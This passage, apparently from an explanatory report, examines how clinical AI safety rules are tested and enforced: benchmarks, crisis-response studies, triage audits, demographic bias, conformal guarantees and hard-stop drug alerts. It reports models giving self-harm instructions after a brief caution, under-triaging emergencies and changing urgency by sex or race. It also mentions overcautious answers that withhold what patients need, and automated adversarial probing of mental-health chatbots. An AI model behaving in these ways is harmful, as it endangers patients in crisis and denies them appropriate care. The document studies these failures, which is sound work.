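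The original HealthBench uses what *ClinConsensus* (2026) calls compensatory scoring, in which good content can make up for bad. If a marking scheme gives 80 points for sound clinical advice and 20 for a crisis number, a reply with excellent advice and no crisis number scores 80, although it broke an absolute rule. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) also criticizes HealthBench for deducting points for unsafe content only if clinicians listed that content in advance for that question. A dangerous suggestion that nobody foresaw therefore loses no points.

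PatientSafetyBench comes closer to testing rules. It appears to be the set of 466 patient questions that the CareGuardAI paper calls PatientSafeBench. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lists its five categories: dangerous advice, overconfident diagnosis, unlicensed practice, misinformation and discrimination. A language-model judge scores each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and *MedRiskEval* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, counts a 2 as safe. It compares models by their average scores, which were around 1.95 for one family of medical models. A model could average 1.95 with every answer scoring 1 or 2, and so no violations, or with about 24 percent of its answers scoring 5 and the rest scoring 1.

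A pass-or-fail count is more useful for an absolute rule. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) fails any response that contains even one error from a fixed list that includes prescribing and false reassurance, and reports these failures separately from answer quality. Such a list has to include omissions, because a chatbot that refused every question would pass most tests of prohibitions. *IatroBench* (2026) tests for omissions with 60 scenarios in which the answer a patient needs conflicts with the cautious answer that safety training encourages.

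### LingSante MedGuardBench

LingSante MedGuardBench tests learned filters instead of chatbots. (A different benchmark, which checks prescriptions against patient profiles, is also called MedGuardBench.) The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes 7,294 pairs of replies, one safe and one unsafe, to the same task. A filter classifies every reply. Its F1 score combines the share of unsafe replies it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Half the replies are unsafe, so guessing scores about 50.

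The team's largest filter, with 27 billion parameters, averaged 87.4 across the benchmark's 11 parts, the highest of any model in the comparison. But it scored only 59.1 on drug interactions and 63.1 on contraindications, so it was not much better than guessing on the standard example of a hard constraint in medicine. No other model scored above 60.5 on interactions or 66.7 on contraindications.

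Labeling errors in the benchmark probably don't explain this. Physicians checked 500 of the safety examples and agreed with 98.6 percent of the labels, all but seven. Drug cases make up almost half of the safety records, so even if all seven concerned drugs, they would affect only about 3 percent of the drug cases in the sample.

The benchmark also contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Its 2,443 drug pairs cover only 699 distinct reasons for treatment, and according to the report, separate records are not necessarily independent cases.

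One training method produced a filter that tended to label replies as safe. If testers used a filter like that to check for violations, they could find none in a chatbot that often broke the rules.

### Five models and 2,044 messages

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) tested how five language models handle mental-health crises. Each model received 2,044 messages from public datasets, three times each, which gave 30,660 replies in total. GPT-4o-mini scored every reply three times on a scale from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), following a protocol that the psychologists and other experts on the team had helped to write.

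| Model | Harmful replies, all messages (6,132 replies) | Harmful replies, self-harm messages (417 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.26% | 1.2% at most |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The overall rates look reassuring mainly because 60.2 percent of the messages showed no crisis. Grok 4 Fast's rate for self-harm was more than six times its overall rate. Many of its harmful replies opened with a brief caution and then gave instructions for the dangerous behaviour. All five models had trouble with indirect messages, such as a request for information from someone who did not mention their distress.

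These figures probably understate the problem, because a reply counts as harmful only if the judge gave it the lowest score all three times. In one example, GPT-4o-mini answered a question about injuring oneself without pain as if it were a general-knowledge question. The judge gave the answer a 2, so it was not counted as harmful.

The judge was also one of the five models under test. In a check against two human raters, its scores were within one point of theirs for 84.2 percent of replies, while the humans were within one point of each other for 95.3 percent. Its scores were not too high or too low overall, but a one-point error can move a reply in or out of the harmful category.

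The 417 self-harm replies come from only 139 messages, so they are not 417 independent tests. The models received each message with no instructions or earlier conversation, so the study measures what they do by themselves. A clinic's chatbot with an enforcement layer might do better. The models were also small or inexpensive versions from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better or worse.

### An independent test of ChatGPT Health

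OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. The following month, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of the live product. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases, and the researchers submitted each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. They asked ChatGPT Health to choose one of four answers, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

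| Cases | Replies | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Severe asthma attack | 32 | 28 advised care within 24–48 hours instead of emergency care |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid | 32 | 5 made the same error |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (a supplementary test) | 128 | None |
| Problems suitable for home care | 128 | 83 recommended more urgent care than necessary |

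The study found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52 percent of emergencies, or 33 of 64 replies. Those replies covered only two conditions, asthma and ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Testing ketoacidosis alone would have given a figure of 16 percent. The 52 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how many emergencies the product misses, but the 33 errors are more than enough to show that it does not always send emergencies to hospital.

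The supplementary test has the same weakness. If all 128 clean replies were independent, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 2.3 percent. If the four conditions count as four tests of how the product handles different kinds of emergency, the limit is 53 percent.

The researchers also tested 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health has a banner that links to the 988 crisis line, and it appeared for only 4 of them. It did not appear in any of the 160 replies to the other 10. Three of the patients described thoughts of suicide and had a method in mind. The researchers wrote two versions of each of these patients' cases, with and without medical findings such as test results, and only one of the six versions triggered the banner.

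One of these patients had thought about taking pills. The banner appeared in all 16 replies when the case described only symptoms, but in none of 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, although the patient's risk of suicide was the same. Testers who used only the version without laboratory results would have recorded 16 passes and missed the failure.

Requiring one of four answers may have affected the triage results, since a normal reply could say "wait, but go to hospital if you get worse". *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) makes this objection to how researchers have tested consumer health AI. The objection applies less to the banner, which is separate from the four-way choice. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the product at a single point in time, and updates may since have changed either behaviour.

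Newer general-purpose chatbots made similar errors in a blinded study of breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk replies, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 of 50, and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50. With so few replies, ChatGPT-5.5's result is compatible with a true error rate of about 2 to 19 percent.

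### Searching for failures

In adversarial testing, testers look for conversations in which a system fails. If a violation occurs in one in 100,000 ordinary conversations, testers who sample at random need about 300,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If they can find a type of conversation in which it occurs once in 100, they need about 300 of that type.

*TherapyProbe* (2026) automates such a search for mental-health chatbots. One language model plays patients with 12 profiles and adapts to the chatbot's replies. Another looks for failures, such as not recognising distress that builds up indirectly over several messages. The software then explores the conversations that seem most likely to end in a serious failure. This can uncover problems that a list of single questions would miss, though a person still needs to confirm each one.

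A failure found this way is a counterexample that developers can study and add to later tests. The failure rate in adversarial conversations is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use, because testers choose conversations that are likely to fail. When testers find no failures, the result is also hard to interpret, because they may have run out of ideas before finding one that exists. A solver that finds no counterexample, by contrast, has covered every case in its model.

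### Monitoring after release

Monitoring covers the real patients and the current version of the software, which tests before release can only approximate. Because software can record every block, alert and tool call, monitoring can reliably count events that leave a definite trace, such as an order for a forbidden drug. It can also reveal sudden changes. If a clinic's chatbot normally sends about 40 crisis alerts a day but sends 10 a day after an update, staff should investigate even if no one has found a missed case yet.

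Violations that depend on meaning are much harder to find. If a chatbot misses a sign of self-harm, the log looks the same as for a routine question, so staff can find the case only by reading conversations that nothing flagged. If a rule applies to 10,000 conversations a day and the system breaks it once in 100,000, there will be a violation about every ten days. If staff read a random 1 percent of these conversations and recognise 85 percent of the violations they read, they will find one roughly every three years. Reading more of the conversations that seem risky will help them find some violations sooner, but not those in conversations that seem routine.

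The log also stops when the conversation does. If a patient follows bad advice and goes to a hospital with no connection to the company, the company may never learn of it. Complaints and hospital reports reveal some of these cases.

A company can use two sources to estimate how many violations it has missed. Suppose the automatic monitor finds 30 in a year and staff report 20, with 15 appearing in both. Staff reported half of the monitor's 30. If they also reported half of all violations, there were 40 in total, and both sources missed 5. The estimate assumes that the two sources miss cases independently. If both tend to miss cases in which a patient hints at self-harm without mentioning it, the true number is higher.

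## Why can a rule hold for some patients and fail for others?

Suppose a hospital's software must call a doctor whenever a patient's blood oxygen falls below 92 percent. The same rule may not protect every patient equally. A level of 92 percent can be more dangerous for one patient than for another. The sensor may read too high on some patients' skin. The record may lack the reading or contain a mistake. If patients describe their symptoms to a chatbot instead, it may misunderstand how some of them describe being short of breath.

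When a rule fails for one group of patients, the developer needs to know whether the cause is the threshold, the patients' records or the sensor, because each requires a different fix.

### One threshold, different risks

A resting heart rate of 140 is normal in a newborn and alarming in an adult. Pregnancy also changes some limits. The kidneys filter more blood, so creatinine normally falls. A level of 1.2 mg/dL is unremarkable in many men, but under American obstetric guidance, anything above 1.1 is a possible sign that preeclampsia is affecting the kidneys. A rule that alerts a doctor at 1.4 would miss a pregnant patient at 1.2, even though it worked as written.

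The specification should treat patients differently according to age and pregnancy, so it needs both as inputs, along with a default for when pregnancy status is missing from the record. A single limit can also reduce a model's benefit more for one group than for another. The GlucOS clamp, for example, removed most of the learned model's benefit for simulated adolescents but little of it for adults.

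### Less accurate measurements

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and the pigment in dark skin absorbs some of that light. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken at about the same time. When the oximeter read 92 to 96 percent, the blood sample showed a level below 88 percent in 11.7 percent of measurements from Black patients and 3.6 percent of those from White patients. A rule that acts only on readings below 92 percent would have missed all of these dangerously low levels.

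The hospital could raise the limit to 94 percent for everyone, which would catch more of the patients the rule misses but also call doctors to many patients who are well. A separate limit for Black patients would be a crude fix, because recorded race is only a rough guide to skin pigmentation.

Improving an equation can move its errors from one group of patients to another, as happened with estimates of kidney function. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the 2021 equation, compared its estimates with directly measured kidney function. At the median, the estimates were 3.6 mL/min/1.73 m² too low for Black participants and 3.9 too high for everyone else. The older equation's estimates had been 3.7 too high for Black participants and 0.5 too high for everyone else. If the new errors also apply near metformin's limit of 30, the software would block the drug for a typical Black patient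 whose true value is 32 and permit it for a typical non-Black patient whose true value is 28. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, to the equation narrows the gap.

### Wrong and missing records

About 10 percent of patients in the United States have a penicillin allergy on record, but when allergists test these patients, more than 90 percent can take the drug safely. Among 1,000 patients, a rule that withholds penicillin from anyone with a recorded allergy would therefore deny it to about 100, at least 90 of whom could safely have it. Women are more likely than men to have a recorded allergy, so the rule probably denies them the drug unnecessarily more often.

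Blank allergy histories are also more common among people who have just moved to the country than among long-standing patients. If the rule fails closed, blocking penicillin when the history is blank, these patients miss out on the drug. If it fails open, they face a higher risk of an allergic reaction.

Tests on stored records cannot reveal either problem. To find out how well the rule protects people, the hospital has to interview or test a sample of patients from each group and compare the results with their records.

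### Words the system misreads

In parts of the American South, a patient who says "I fell out this morning" means she fainted. A fact extractor trained mainly on standard medical English might record a fall instead, and a rule about fainting would not apply to her. An interpreter or a translation program can also change the meaning.

A recommendation can also change when friends or family play down the patient's symptoms, as they did in some of the ChatGPT Health cases that Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote. In borderline cases, this multiplied the odds of a changed recommendation by 11.7 (95 percent confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most changes were towards less urgent care. If 5 percent of recommendations would otherwise change, that odds ratio would raise the share to 38 percent. Race, sex and barriers to care had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out differences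 that would matter to patients.

### Changing one detail about the patient

Researchers can test for unequal treatment by giving a model the same case twice and changing one detail. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to 352 children's emergency visits. Each model rated each visit from 1 (most urgent) to 5, then rated it again with an added phrase, such as one saying that the family needed an interpreter. The prompt included an instruction to ignore such details. The table shows the results for five of the nine models analysed when the phrase gave the child's race or language.

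| Model | Same rating | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned for triage | 95.4% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8% | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT (medical) | 59.5% | 31.3% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.2% | 21.3% | 31.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-Text-IT (medical) | 28.3% | 27.4% | 44.3% |

Neither size nor medical training made a model stable. But these figures overstate the effect of race and language, because almost any extra phrase can change a model's answer. Stating that the family spoke English changed 19.0 percent of the original Qwen model's ratings, and stating that they needed an interpreter changed 25.9 percent. A better measure of the effect of language is the difference between the two phrases. With the interpreter phrase, the model lowered the urgency less often (8.8 percent against 14.2) and raised it more often (17.1 against 4.8), so in this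 test it was more cautious with families who needed an interpreter. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) makes a related criticism of the whole field, that researchers rarely compare how many answers change with how many would change if they altered nothing.

Some changes in urgency are justified. An ambulance crew that phones ahead may be signalling that the child is seriously ill, and concern about safety at home may be a reason to see a child sooner. Aljohani and colleagues therefore left these details out of their main measure of bias. The fine-tuned model's response to a family's neighbourhood is harder to defend. Although the symptoms were identical, the model lowered the urgency for 5.1 percent of children when the phrase described a well-off area and for 1.1 percent when it described a deprived one.

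A model that ignored every added phrase would seem perfectly fair but be useless, so the researchers added dangerous findings to check that the models responded to them. When they added that the child was having a seizure, the fine-tuned model raised the urgency in every case and the original model did so in 85.8 percent of cases.

Patients' outcomes are a firmer test of whether a difference is justified. The pain-management paper summarises an emergency-triage audit that used outcomes and found harmful changes in priority linked to psychiatric history, frequent visits, homelessness, age and substance use, but none linked to race, language or insurance.

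A patient's sex can greatly change a model's advice. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) gave three models the same neurological symptoms and counted how often they recommended the emergency room, with 30 replies for each type of patient.

| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
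| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |

At 65 the difference disappeared in all three models. The models rated the symptoms as similarly severe throughout but attributed them to different diagnoses. Some neurological conditions are more common in young women, so a different list of likely causes could be reasonable. That does not justify less urgency, because a dangerous cause can remain possible even when a harmless one is most likely. The 30 replies demonstrate a failure, but they all concern one set of symptoms, so they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

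*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which swapped the sex and name of emergency patients, found the bias concentrated in older women. The direction also varied with race. GPT-4.1-Nano treated the sexes almost equally overall, but among Asian patients it underestimated urgency for women only 0.77 times as often as for men. A developer who corrected for the average difference between the sexes could therefore make the advice worse for some patients. The study compared models' answers and did not measure whether patients would have been harmed.

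A rule about mental-health referrals may fail for some patients because the model refers them too often. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* analysed 136,000 responses from ten models to bowel complaints. The odds of a recommendation for a mental-health assessment were 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients as for the comparison group, and 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women. Homelessness is associated with mental illness, so a clinician might defend asking homeless patients about their mental health, but referring them because of that label alone means assuming a problem they never mentioned.

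A poor result in one group does not prove that a system performs worse for that group than for others. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 replies, Gemini in 8 and Doubao in 4. The study included no younger patients for comparison, so it cannot show whether age made any difference.

### Guarantees that hold only on average

Conformal prediction adds a guaranteed margin of error to a model's predictions. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how long patients will stay, with a margin that contains the true length 90 percent of the time. The developer checks how wrong the model was for each of 1,000 past patients and chooses a margin that contains about 900 of the errors. If new patients resemble the old ones, the margin will contain about 90 percent of their stays, however poor the model is.

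The 90 percent is an average over all patients. Suppose the margin is two days and 100 of the 1,000 patients are on dialysis:

| Patients | Number | Within two days of the prediction | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not on dialysis | 900 | 819 | 91% |
| On dialysis | 100 | 81 | 81% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The guarantee holds, but the margin fails dialysis patients more than twice as often as it fails the others.

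*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi) reports that coverage in intensive-care data was 90 percent overall but 82 percent among patients with few missing measurements. Setting separate margins for patients with more and less missing data roughly halved the largest gap. This removed the part of the gap that came from pooling unlike patients, but could not remove the part that appears when patients in the same group differ between hospitals. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) also reports smaller gaps between subgroups, using a different way of forming the groups.

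Separate margins need enough patients in each group. The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of past patients a hospital might have used, so coverage with the one set it has can fall below the target. With 50 past patients and a target of 90 percent, about one hospital in nine would have coverage below 85 percent. With 1,000, coverage would usually be between 88 and 92 percent. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory* (2025) reports such a shortfall with medical images and describes repeated recalibration on new patients as infeasible for clinics.

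A limit on harmful actions can also hold overall but fail for one group. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, studied alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. Their software could keep an alarm, silence it or leave it for review, with a guarantee that at most 5 percent of silenced alarms would be genuine. Among silenced alarms, 2.9 percent were genuine when all the monitor's signals were available (180 of 6,133), compared with 7.5 percent when the monitor had no usable pulse signal (16 of 213). The overall rate stayed within the limit because the second group made up only 6 percent of the data.

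The guarantee also covers only the share of silenced alarms that are genuine, whereas a patient would want to know how likely the software is to silence a genuine alarm. When the researchers allowed up to 10 percent of silenced alarms to be genuine, the software met that limit but still silenced 690 of 4,323 genuine alarms, or 16 percent.

### Safety contracts for predicted hospital stays

A software "contract" states what must be true before the software runs, what must be true of its output and what must stay true throughout. In *Designing Safety Specifications for Clinical AI*, Ahmed (2025) wrote such contracts for models that predict length of stay and tested them on MIMIC-IV, which holds one hospital's records, and on a second dataset modelled on eICU, which covers many hospitals.

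Before a prediction, the contracts checked that the data were intact, that they matched the moment of prediction and that the software had handled incomplete stays correctly. Afterward, they checked that the output was a permissible value and that the number of alerts stayed within a set limit. Throughout, they required the system to meet targets for coverage and calibration (whether predicted risks match what happens) and to maintain equity between subgroups.

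The contracts revealed failures that the usual accuracy scores did not show. On the multi-hospital data, the average error was acceptable but coverage was far too low. Some models had well-calibrated risk estimates but still exceeded the alert limit, which can happen when a ward has many patients at moderate risk. If 200 patients each have an accurately estimated risk of 30 percent and the software sends an alert at 25 percent, the staff get 200 alerts. Fairness gaps also differed between the two datasets, so a model that passed in one setting could fail in the other.

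Widening the margin, changing the alert threshold or the patients it applied to, and recalibrating the risks often fixed the problem without making predictions less accurate. Other failures needed a better model or a change of policy. Only some of these contracts are hard constraints for an individual patient. Software can reject an impossible output immediately, but a drop in coverage for one group becomes detectable only after many patients, some of whom have already received unreliable predictions.

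### How many tests each group needs

Testing 20 rules in 12 patient groups means testing 240 combinations. By the earlier formula for clean runs, a developer needs 299 cases without a violation to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the violation rate in one combination is below 1 percent.

Testing all 240 this way leaves plenty of room for luck. If the true rate were exactly 1 percent everywhere, about 12 combinations would still produce 299 clean results. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the permitted 5 percent chance of error among all the combinations:

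```
Each limit separately:   0.99^n ≤ 0.05        n = 299
                         240 × 299 = 71,760 cases
All limits together:     0.99^n ≤ 0.05/240    n = 844
                         240 × 844 = 202,560 cases
```

Overlapping groups can reduce the total, since a pregnant 17-year-old who needs an interpreter counts towards three of them, and the correction is still valid. But a system might be safe for each of those groups and fail for a patient who belongs to all three. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found biases in emergency triage that depended on the combination of sex and race. Five age bands, two sexes, five ethnic groups and two language categories make 100 combinations, and testing 20 rules in each would take 598,000 clean cases even without the correction.

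Testing is also impractical for rare diseases. If a disease affects one patient in 10,000, a developer would have to search about three million records to find 299 people with it. For these patients, a proof about the explicit rules and a review by specialists usually provide better evidence than a violation rate.

### Simulated patients, long conversations and local numbers

Language models can generate enough simulated patients to fill every combination. But 299 simulated cases without a violation bound the violation rate only for patients like the simulated ones, and models do not generate realistic populations. The pain-management paper cites Zack and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 produced stereotyped cases and did not reproduce how conditions vary between demographic groups.

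Tidy cases can also be too easy. Aljohani and colleagues repeated their experiment with 245 handbook-style cases. Adding a phrase about race or language left GPT-OSS-120B's rating unchanged in 74 percent of the handbook cases but only 47 percent of the real visits. Simulated patients are therefore better for finding failures than for showing that failures are rare.

Most test conversations are short, but some patients need long ones because they are confused, have several illnesses or are speaking a second language. If a chatbot has an independent 0.1 percent chance of breaking a rule in each reply, it will break the rule at least once in about 0.5 percent of conversations with five replies and 5.8 percent of those with 60. The chance per reply may also rise as a conversation gets longer, for instance if the chatbot no longer takes into account an allergy the patient mentioned 50 messages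 ago. Tests should therefore include conversations as long as those of real patients and count each whole conversation as one case.

A rule can also fail because of where the patient is. A check that accepts only US crisis numbers would pass a reply that gives 988 to someone in Manchester, where the Samaritans answer on 116 123 and the emergency number is 999. The specification needs the patient's country as an input, a maintained list of crisis and emergency numbers, and an instruction for when the country is unknown.

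### Local validation and abstention

Hospitals differ in their patients, laboratory methods and record-keeping, so each should test a system on its own data before relying on it. For example, Kim and colleagues proposed a mammography scheme that sets its cutoffs by the share of cleared patients who are truly free of cancer, which depends on how common cancer is. Suppose software detects 95 percent of cancers and correctly clears half of healthy patients. If 1 percent of patients have cancer, about 0.1 percent of those it clears will have it. If 10 percent have cancer, the figure rises to 1.1 percent with the same software. Kim and colleagues also warn that their strictest cutoffs may be unstable because they rest on a few extreme scores among 1,000 cases.

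Some models may transfer to new settings better than others. Lee and colleagues found language models more robust than conventional machine learning when the patients changed or data were missing. Local testing is still necessary, but it provides little evidence about small groups. A hospital that tests a rule on 60 pregnant patients and sees no violations can rule out only violation rates above about 5 percent. Hospitals could pool their results if they use the same specification and software version. Duke-Margolis' *AI Safety in Health Systems* recommends that each health system keep a central inventory of its AI tools and include AI problems in its existing safety reporting, which would make pooling easier.

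A system can abstain, meaning it declines to act and passes the case to a person, without a precise violation rate for every group. In the alarm study, the software could never silence an alarm when the pulse signal is missing. Syed and Yasaei consider this a minor loss because so few alarms are affected, whereas a separate guarantee for that group would need far more data. They had 1,555 labelled alarms for calibration and estimated that even the overall 5 percent guarantee would need about 4,000 to succeed in every run with their full set of candidate settings.

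A system that chooses when to abstain needs more evidence than a guarantee that holds on average across all patients. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* calls for two guarantees. The first limits errors among the patients on whom clinicians act. The second requires that the possible diagnoses listed for the remaining patients include the right one at a target rate. An average guarantee provides neither, because errors can be concentrated among the patients who receive treatment.

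Abstention can also make care less equal. Suppose a system abstains for 10 percent of English speakers and 40 percent of patients who need an interpreter, and each patient it sends to a nurse instead waits two hours. This adds an average of 12 minutes per patient for English speakers and 48 minutes for those who need an interpreter, even if the system never breaks a rule.

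## What does an absolute rule cost, and who may override it?

The clearest evidence of how an absolute rule can harm patients comes from the warfarin trial mentioned earlier, which tested a block on a dangerous drug combination.

### The warfarin trial

Warfarin makes blood less likely to clot, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs for one patient, but some clinicians went ahead anyway. In *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to either the usual phone calls or software that blocked the order.

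The researchers called the block "nearly" hard because clinicians could get around it in two ways. They could phone the pharmacy, or they could enter on screen that the antibiotic was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. Strom and Schinnar (2011) report in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* that clinicians used the on-screen exception only seven times.

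The researchers counted a "desired response" whenever a clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2 percent) in the block group and after 20 of the 148 orders that would have triggered an alert (13.5 percent) in the comparison group. The share of orders that clinicians repeated was therefore about half as large in the block group, at 42.8 percent compared with 86.5 percent. The block worked best in the first three months and steadily less well after that.

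The trial was planned to last seven months, but the university's ethics board stopped it after six because treatment had been delayed for four patients in the block group. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as preventive treatment. The other two received warfarin one day and three days late. The board had originally been so sure the block would work that it doubted whether withholding it from the comparison group was ethical.

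Strom told Reuters Health that clinicians probably got distracted partway through an order and never phoned the pharmacy, according to *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* in International Business Times. In the comparison group, the pharmacist had to make the call, and a missed call could leave a patient on both drugs. The block group's clinicians had to call instead, so a missed call could leave a patient without a drug they needed.

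The wording of the alert may also have contributed. It mentioned an urgent-need exception only for the antibiotic. If the clinician ordered warfarin for a patient already taking the antibiotic, the instruction was to stop the antibiotic, which did not work for patients who needed both drugs.

### What the trial did not measure

Accounts differ on whether the delays harmed anyone. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, said they did not. But Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying the block "actually hurt people". The researchers checked the four patients' electronic records and found no infection or clotting problem that the delays could have caused. Strom may have regarded the delays themselves as harm.

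The trial also did not establish whether the block prevented any bleeding. The researchers measured what clinicians ordered, and Strom and Schinnar say that someone would have to review the records of patients who received both drugs to find out how many had complications. The trial's main measure could count a harmful decision as a success, since a clinician who gave up on a drug the patient needed had made the "desired response".

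In an editorial published with the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital argued that the delay put these patients at greater risk than the drug combination did. The antibiotic is the best treatment for some serious infections. The hospitals went back to phone calls from pharmacists, and about 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

### Hard stops and weaker warnings

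The trial is unusual in having looked for harm. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 studies, most of which reported improvements in care. Four compared hard stops directly with warnings that clinicians could dismiss after giving a reason, and three of those favoured the hard stop. But none of the 32 compared how often patients were harmed under the two kinds of alert, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*.

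Evidence on alerts in general has the same gap. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, found better prescribing in 58 of 69 studies, but only 11 reported what happened to patients. Seven of those 11 found a benefit. Most of the 69 studies did not meet the review's quality criteria. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* concludes that the net benefit is hard to estimate because researchers usually measure benefits and harms in separate studies.

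Clinicians dismiss weaker warnings very often. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies with average override rates between 46.2 and 96.2 percent. Many of these overrides were reasonable. In the individual studies that the review lists, assessors approved of 83 to 100 percent of overrides of allergy alerts. For drug interactions the range was 0 to 84 percent, and for kidney function it was 12 to 87.5 percent. (The abstract gives somewhat different ranges.)

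*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports on 496 overrides of interaction alerts in American primary care, of which assessors judged 338 appropriate. If the alerts had been hard stops with no exceptions, they would have prevented the 158 inappropriate prescriptions, but also the 338 appropriate ones. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so the proportions may differ for others.

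### Workarounds, lost trust and old rules

A rule that blocks too much also changes how people use the software. Three of the ten studies of user experience in the review by Powers and colleagues found that clinicians did not readily accept hard stops and worked around them. In one, clinicians avoided a chemotherapy note template because it contained hard stops. In another, the researchers suspected that clinicians were entering false data to stay below the threshold for the block.

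False data can do more damage than an open override. If a doctor enters a falsely high kidney-function result so that the system will approve a drug, every other rule that uses the result will use the false value too, and the log will show that the system followed every rule. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), a medication-safety bulletin, recommends involving physicians and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops to reduce this risk.

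Frequent false alarms also make people less likely to take a real one seriously. The Therac-25 often paused with unexplained error messages, and its operators got used to pressing a key to continue. Leveson and Turner describe an operator in Tyler who pressed the key after an overdose and gave the patient a second one.

Hospitals may keep a rule long after the evidence for it has changed, as would have happened if software had enforced metformin's original kidney limit. *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems* reports that none of the staff interviewed at Australian hospitals could point to evidence of how well their own hospital's alerts worked. One said that alerts were "hard to take out after we put in". *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* quotes an administrator who described coding the state's limits into the record system so that clinicians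 "cannot prescribe for more than that". If the state changed its limits, every hospital that had coded them in would have to find and update its own copy.

A hard stop can also prevent a hospital from learning that a rule is wrong. If clinicians can override a drug warning, the hospital can see how the patients who received the drug did, but a perfectly enforced block leaves no such patients to study.

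### The case for allowing no exceptions

People tend to ask for exceptions under pressure, when mistakes are most likely. An emergency can justify an unusual dose, but it can also lead a doctor to open the wrong patient's record or type milligrams instead of micrograms. That doctor will be just as sure of the order as one with a good reason for it.

Whether to allow overrides depends partly on how many requests are justified. Let q be that share, B the harm of refusing a justified request, and H the harm of granting a mistaken one. If the person who decides approves every justified request and catches a share d of the mistaken ones, overrides do less expected harm when

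```
q·B > (1 − q)·(1 − d)·H
```

A hospital might limit how fast potassium may enter a vein. If 5 percent of requests to exceed the limit are justified, B is 10, H is 100, and the approver catches 80 percent of mistakes, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 19, so the hospital should allow no exceptions. For the interaction alerts in primary care, q was 0.68. If B and H are both 10, allowing overrides does less harm than forbidding them even if nobody catches any mistakes, because 6.8 is more than 3.2. All these values except 0.68 are invented, and q may fall once an override becomes easy to get.

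For some rules, q is practically zero. Vincristine, a chemotherapy drug, is nearly always fatal if someone injects it into the spinal canal, and no patient needs it there. Strom's example of a suitable hard stop was blocking a prescription of isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman.

### The case for overrides

Nobody can foresee every patient when writing a specification. The designers of the warfarin block made an exception for one form of preventive use of the antibiotic, yet one of the four patients whose care was delayed still missed preventive treatment.

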